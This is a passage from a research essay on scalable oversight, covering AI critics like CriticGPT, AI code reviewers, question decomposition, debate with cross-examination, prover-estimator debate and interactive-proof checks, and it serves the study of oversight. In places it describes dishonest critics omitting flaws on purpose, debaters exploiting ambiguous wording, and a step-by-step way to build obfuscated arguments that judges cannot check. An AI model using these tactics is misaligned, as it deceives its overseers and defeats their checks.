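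The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. When there was no known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better. The researchers trained a reward model to predict such ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

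A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers controlled this balance with a search. They repeatedly made the critic quote another part of the program and comment on it, keeping the most promising versions at each step. From the resulting 28 critiques, they selected the one with the highest value of

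*r* + *λn*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.4 with five. With *λ* at 0.1, the search picks the short one (2.2 against 1.9). With *λ* at 0.3, it picks the long one (2.9 against 2.6). McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most.

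### People with a critic, and either alone

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the programs, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers think this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

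Other contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. They often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. On naturally occurring bugs, their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. People therefore contributed mostly by removing bad comments.

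OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This means that when another contractor compared two reviews, they preferred the one written with CriticGPT's help in 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure doesn't measure how often people correctly accepted or rejected a program. The announcement also reports that bugs invented by CriticGPT sometimes led people to make labelling mistakes.

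McAleese's team also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The difference probably overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the critic also selected which answers the people with critiques reviewed.

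### Finding flaws and choosing the right answer

Both OpenAI teams also tested whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers, and neither found a clear benefit from its model's critiques.

McAleese's team gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming puzzle, only one of which passed all the tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak, because they had sampled many solutions to find a pair that was hard to tell apart but used only one critique of each. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search.

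Saunders's team first used a similar task, in which people compared answers and the combined judgement of five unaided people counted as correct. Critiques written by people produced a significant improvement, but the model's critiques had only a small effect that could have been chance. The researchers then asked people to list flaws instead, because this made the effect of help easier to measure. So good critiques can help people choose between answers, but the main results come from a task that suits critiques better than most evaluation does, because almost any answer has some flaw and an evaluator has to judge whether the flaws matter.

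In a more recent experiment, reported in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people reviewed either a model's answers to exam questions or its critiques of those answers. On Chinese university-entrance mathematics, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 46.1% of the time. People were right 53.1% of the time when they reviewed its answers and 56.3% when they reviewed its critiques, a difference of about three points. On an English exam, with a larger model, people took 15.5 minutes to review critiques and 22.4 minutes to answer the questions themselves.

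### Developers who start from an AI review

A list of flaws may direct people's attention away from everything not on the list. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) tested this with 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and asked each developer to review three different programs: one from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that covered every planted problem. The researchers had written the complete review themselves but presented it as the work of an AI. They compared 72 reviews across the three conditions.

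| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers working alone found half of the planted problems. With GPT-4's review, they reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones, which other developers rated as more serious than the extra problems GPT-4 had raised. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers added very few others. If they had kept the planted problems in the reviews and found half of the rest, they would have found about 71%.

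That estimate is too optimistic, because people and GPT-4 probably find many of the same easy problems. The experiment was also small, and the differences in time were not statistically significant. But the developers' comments clustered around the lines the supplied review mentioned, which suggests they searched less elsewhere.

Developers who were given the complete review adopted its correct list, so in this experiment the helper's omissions did more damage than people's distrust. That review contained no false comments, so it can't show how well developers would have rejected them. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves before they see the AI's comments. They did not test this order, and it would not save time.

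A shared critique may also make people's judgements more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too little to establish an effect, but it illustrates a risk in combining several people's verdicts. People who all start from the same critique may all miss the same flaw.

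### What false critiques cost

None of these experiments directly measured how often people accept a false critique, though two provide partial figures. The researchers could have planted false critiques, as they planted flaws, and counted how many of them people accepted. In the summary experiment, about 29% of the criticisms from people with help were invalid, but they had written some of these themselves. The developers in Tufano's study kept an average of 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had listed, but the researchers did not report how many of those were false.

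OpenAI now runs an AI reviewer on all changes to its internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they chose which comments it should show. They trained it to make comments whose benefit exceeds their cost, which they express as

value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is what it saves if it is, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the further harm from a false alarm. Suppose a bug would take 120 minutes to fix later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. The comment is then worth showing if *p* is above 25/130, or about 19%. A style comment that would save only five minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right.

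This explains why the team accepts missing some bugs to keep false alarms down. Developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. But the formula treats each comment separately, so it leaves out the effect Tufano's team observed, in which comments on one part of a program lead people to search less for problems in the rest.

Authors change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same system, Trębacz describes several comments that looked wrong until an hour of close study showed that the AI was right. Even very experienced engineers hired to assess the comments found it hard to judge them when the code wasn't their own. So although an evaluator can check critiques one at a time, each check may take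 longer than the format's advocates assume.

Other workplaces report both savings and added work. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), AI explanations cut the time people needed to check an automatic bug-finder's warning from about ten minutes to three. The warnings had narrow, well-defined meanings, and most were about how programs use memory. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no consistent savings in time or effort at a company that introduced an AI reviewer, and people wrote about as many comments as before.

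*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their own comments. Total review time was 3.0% higher with the fixes shown, though this could have been chance (p = 0.095). Reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes. Meta then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

### Minor points and missing flaws

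CriticGPT's sample reviews show how a real flaw can get lost among lesser ones. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, so a file in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT's review flagged this flaw, but also flagged that the program could only read files and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. McAleese's team considered the last two warnings overstated. A reader with little time or knowledge of security might treat all three as equally serious.

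Ranking the comments or showing fewer would help with this, but ranking can't reveal a flaw that the critic never mentions. Training can cause such omissions. Before the researchers added the search, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. OpenAI also notes that the work covered only errors a critic can point to in one place, while real mistakes may be spread over many parts of an answer.

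Stronger models have not removed the problem. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Omissions may be harder to criticise because a comment normally refers to something on the page. The judges in Ought's experiment had the same difficulty with missing evidence.

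Combining several critics is therefore promising, but Litvak didn't count false alarms. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), adding AI reviewers caught more of the important bugs but also raised more false alarms. Having a model then check the comments removed false alarms, but sometimes also removed comments that identified important bugs.

Running the same critic several times may add little. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer examined a function that used the wrong method to estimate values between known rates. In all five runs, it raised a side issue about whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct. An evaluator who reads such a review gets a plausible criticism along with a false assurance.

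A dishonest critic could leave out flaws on purpose. This matters at OpenAI because the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for the problem by comparing how code authors respond to the reviewer's comments. Code authors made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by the AI and 53% of those on code written by people. The team takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on the AI's own code. But the rates cover only comments the reviewer made, so they provide little evidence about flaws it left out. Of the problems people had already identified, the reviewer found a larger share in human-written code than in AI-written code.

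The team also worries that developers will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe, and Trębacz reports that some have started to do so. So far, the company has seen fewer changes that later needed a bug fix, though other improvements could have contributed.

### A finished review or questions on demand

An evaluator who suspects an omission could ask about it if the critic could answer questions. McAleese's team thought a single critique might be much weaker than a multi-step procedure in which the helper can explain a problem to the user.

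*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared the two formats at the Swedish software company WirelessCar. One version of an AI assistant gave developers a complete review at the start, and the other gave help when they asked for it. Both could search the company's code for relevant context. Developers generally preferred to start with the review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment recorded their preferences but not how many errors they caught. A finished review takes less effort to use than a conversation, but Tufano's results suggest that this convenience may lead people to search less on their own.

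## Single questions put to separate copies of a model

A critic that answers follow-up questions can use those answers to defend its earlier mistakes. An evaluator can prevent this by sending each question to a fresh copy of the model, which has no earlier answer to defend. The evaluator can also require short answers, because a dishonest model has less opportunity to persuade with a "yes" or a date than with a page of argument.

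Separate copies of a model have the same training, so they may all give the same false answer. Comparing their answers is a better way to detect those that the model makes up on the spot. Suppose an evaluator puts a yes-or-no question to five copies. If the model has no settled answer and each copy replies at random, all five will agree about 6% of the time. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time, all five will agree about 77% of the time, whether or not that answer is true.

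### Messages too short to mislead

The argument for short messages comes from Paul Christiano's work on building AI out of many small steps of human reasoning. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he imagines many copies of one person answering a large question together. An attack is a sequence of messages that makes one copy stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding more copies doesn't help if they all read the same argument. He therefore proposes splitting questions until no copy reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack.

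Christiano defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*),

where *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that someone who makes up questions at random, and sometimes splits them into subquestions, would arrive at *Q*. By this measure, a subquestion is simpler than the original if it could have come from many different originals. For example, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If every question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. In other words, at least 32 equally likely originals could have led to it. This would also help an evaluator, since a copy that can't guess why someone is asking will find it harder to slant its answer.

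Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he did not feel that way about a set of 10³⁰. Testing the smaller set seemed feasible, because ten people who each tried a random message every 30 seconds would test about two million a year, and he expected a deliberate search to find attacks at least ten times as often as a random one.

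*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) named this approach low-bandwidth oversight. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set, while a high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as they can. Saunders estimated that Christiano's two figures correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English. Ought's isolated judges exceeded that range, reading up to several hundred characters at a time.

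The limit has to cover everything one person reads, since several short answers can add up to a long message. Twenty-six yes-or-no answers have about 67 million possible combinations, which is still below 10⁸. But four ten-word answers exceed the upper end of Saunders's range.

Such small pieces may leave out knowledge that the task needs. Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A French speaker can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, so the skill can't easily be divided among people who each see a few words. Christiano accepted that translation quality would fall. After enough splitting, the group might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. Christiano hoped the group could still learn to use outside experts safely, but acknowledged the risks of relying on them.

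Christiano was more optimistic about pictures. Saunders quotes his description of playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. The debaters support their answers with simpler and simpler claims, for example about the shape of an ear and then the angle between two lines, until they disagree about a single pixel and the judge looks at it. Christiano thought an honest debater could win this game quite easily. Saunders nevertheless became more nervous about the whole plan after working out how little a low-bandwidth overseer could see.

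### The same subquestions, together and apart

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested splitting a question into subquestions separately from isolating the answers. A language model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In chain-of-thought reasoning, it wrote out its steps before answering. In another method, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in the same text. In factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a fresh context that contained neither the original question nor the rest of the reasoning.

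For example, one question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model split this into subquestions about when each band formed, got the answers 1996 and 2004, and combined them. When a subquestion depended on an earlier answer, the model inserted that answer before sending the subquestion to a new context.

The researchers measured accuracy and also faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what actually led the model to its answer. They couldn't observe faithfulness directly, so they tested it indirectly. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question.

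| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

When the model answered all the subquestions in one context, the user's suggestion lowered its accuracy even more than with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. Having separate copies answer the subquestions made the loss much smaller, probably because those copies never saw the suggestion. The model still lost nine points, perhaps because it saw the suggestion when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers.

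Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four percentage points when the user didn't suggest an answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy, as inferred from the figures, was about 73% with separate contexts and 57% with a single one. At these rates, separate contexts would raise overall accuracy if more than about one question in five came with a misleading suggestion. In a different test, where the correct option in all the worked examples was "A", the three methods did about equally well.

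The sensitivity to inserted mistakes suggests that the answers to the subquestions determine the final answer, so an evaluator has reason to check them. But it also means that one wrong answer from a copy is more likely to make the final answer wrong. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and asked them again when it got no useful reply.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model on four sets of fairly short questions, and no person used the answers to judge anything. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to reason in writing, so the size of these effects may have changed.

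### Questioning an earlier copy

Separate copies can also stop a debater from changing what its claims mean. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The researchers therefore had each debater state several claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

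But narrowing the debate in this way made ambiguous wording more useful to a dishonest debater. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by saying that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first statement, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. A judge who looks at only one of these answers won't notice that the debater has counted 5 twice.

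Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. In the example, the opponent could ask which of the two ranges includes 5.

| The copy's answer | What the opponent challenges |
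|---|---|
| Only the first range | The second range, which now has one prime (7) |
| Only the second range | The first range, which now has two primes (2 and 3) |
| Both ranges | The total, which counts 5 twice |

If the copies give different answers, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. The same problem came up in the physics debates. In one, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and a large air bubble inside it.

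Cross-examination avoids a weakness of prepared lists, because the opponent picks the question after seeing the argument. The volunteer with the lease had no reason to ask about reduced-rent units, but an opponent who had read Schedule C would have had one. The judge also doesn't see most of the questioning, so it takes little of their time.

The evidence that cross-examination works is mostly theoretical. People can't be copied, so the human debaters used substitutes, such as returning to an earlier round and replaying it. The researchers developed the rules mainly by debating among themselves and looking for ways to cheat, and they didn't measure how much cross-examination improved judges' accuracy. They proved that it greatly enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle in principle, but the proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

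### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano then found that cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the false step. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. An honest debater can use a fast test to show that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues that no factor lies below some number *X* and none lies above it. At least one of these last two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

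If the honest debater has to guess which half of an argument contains the error, the chance of guessing correctly ten rounds in a row is 1 in 1,024. Questioning separate copies of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because it doesn't know where the error is either, and every copy can truthfully say so.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that the fast test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because they thought a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had been studying, and a judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest one.

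The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

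Honest arguments can also be long, so distrusting long arguments is not a reliable defence. The researchers wrote out less than half of one honest physics argument and already had about 30 steps. The largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between probabilities of almost 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such claims, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

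Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search for a single error or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions have neither kind of argument. An expert's long experience may justify being 90% sure of something, even if the expert can't write out a proof that a layperson could check.

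### Making the other side find the mistake

In ordinary debate, an honest critic loses if nobody can find the flaw in the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the AI making the argument has to find an error in the critic's estimates instead. This AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely the answers to the subclaims are. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities to dispute, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further in the next round. In the final round, the prover gives a small piece of evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, and the protocol compares a human judgement of that evidence with the estimator's probability.

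Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true while still rejecting the overall claim. Whichever subclaim the prover disputes is probably true, so the estimator's probability was only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the gap shrinks to about one percentage point. The prover's score is proportional to these gaps, so it gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

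The protocol can also work against honest provers, because an estimator can defeat a correct but delicate argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, where *ρ* is a number set in advance. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be overturned before they stopped being a majority, which gives a *ρ* of 4. An argument that needs all 20 of its steps has a *ρ* of 20.

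The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion in its own argument. Under these conditions, an honest prover's expected score in a debate that splits the claim *d* times is at least

1/*ρ*^(*d*+1)

against any estimator. In the other direction, for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score to at most

*P*(right)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

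where *P*(right) is how often the prover's original answer is right and *η* is a margin of error. This second bound holds even if the prover's argument is unstable. A prover that is often wrong therefore can't earn much more than its share of correct answers allows, and training it to maximise its score should push it towards the truth. Both results treat the human judgement in the final round as correct.

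Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but only in the sense of complexity theory. The computation grows with 2^(3*q*)/*η*², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. If *ρ* is 4 and the prover splits the claim five times, the honest prover's guaranteed score is only 1/4,096. The margin *η* must be smaller than that to be useful, so 1/*η*² is more than 16 million.

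The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently. Under the corrected definition, the protocol can still reject a true claim if the prover has no sufficiently stable argument for it. The researchers consider this the safer mistake because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

### How many checks a judge needs

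Even if debaters find every error, the judge has to read what they write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little of a debate the judge could read and still reach the right verdict. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the opponent points to one step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. The researchers also call this cross-examination, although nobody questions an earlier copy of the model.

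For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, the judge has to read at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the opponent's message saying which step to check. The other three bits are the step's claimed result and its two inputs. A calculation with a million steps therefore requires about 23 bits, and one with a trillion steps about 43.

They also prove that if the answer can depend on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, some multiple of log *n* is enough. That multiple can differ between problems, so the researchers' conclusion that a million-bit input takes around 20 queries however complex the problem is seems a little too strong. If the calculation takes *n*² steps, for example, their formula gives 43 queries.

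These numbers are small because the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent always finds the bad step. Debaters fail to find it in an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with limited computing power, or language models, could keep the number of checks this low.

The judge in this calculation also never makes a mistake. A person who read each of 23 bits correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 23 right only 79% of the time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which likewise looks for protocols that need few human judgements, represents the human as an oracle that simply answers each question yes or no.

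### People who make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the person's mistakes in the calculation. One language model defends a fixed claim, and a person checks one detail at a time. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The chance that a false claim passes a check is at most

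*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Here *q* is an upper limit on how often a false claim would pass a check done correctly, and *c* is a lower limit on how often the person does the check correctly. If these limits are the same for each of *n* checks, a false claim passes them all with probability at most *r*^*n*. A true claim passes them all with probability at least (*a* × *c*)^*n*, where *a* is a lower limit on how often an honest model supplies adequate evidence. More checks therefore protect better against false claims, but also give true claims more chances to fail, as with the weakest-link rule in Ought's experiment.

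For example, a model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a correct check still passes 99% of the time. If the organiser does 90% of the checks correctly, *r* is 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. By then, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker and would miss a single conflict only 10% of the time.

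Small checks work much better if each can expose an error anywhere in the answer. Freivalds' check does this for the multiplication of two matrices (tables of numbers). The person multiplies a random list of numbers by both matrices in turn, multiplies the same list by the claimed result, and compares the outcomes. If the claimed result is wrong, the outcomes differ at least half the time, wherever the error is.

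Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with multiplying the matrices directly, keeping the total effort equal. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five checks meet both targets. But the researchers assumed people's reliability instead of measuring it. If direct multiplication put half the assumed mental load on the person, it would also meet both targets, accepting at most 3.4% of false claims, about the same as the five checks, and at least 96.6% of true ones.

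Like the schedule checks, most of the subquestions in the experiments with people covered only their own part of the answer. This was not a problem for the legal checklist in Los Angeles because it covered every requirement, but a random selection from it would have missed some.

The person can still ask follow-up questions, but these don't count as evidence unless they have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing them with random checks. Suppose a person who never errs uses a check that catches false claims half the time. Five passes bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. If each round has a 50% chance of using that check and otherwise uses a follow-up question that may catch nothing, it takes 11 rounds to get below 5%. Follow-up questions could then guide the review without weakening the guarantee, but the review would need about twice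 as many rounds.

The value of *c* is hard to establish because it has to hold no matter what the model writes. A dishonest model could present accurate evidence in a way that makes the person more likely to misread it. People's average success rate with a helpful model wouldn't rule this out. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

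They report simulations in which a second language model takes the person's place and asks the first its own questions instead of using the prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 correct first answers unchanged, and 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair did better on the same exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's correct first answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to judge the replies, in which case asking more questions would not have helped much.

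The theory also doesn't establish whether conversation helps, since a person could run many of the same checks on a finished document. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups: one checks the whole claim at once, one does small checks using a fixed set of evidence, and one does the same small checks but asks the model for evidence as they go. All three would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions. Comparing the last two groups would show whether being able to ask for evidence improves people's verdicts.
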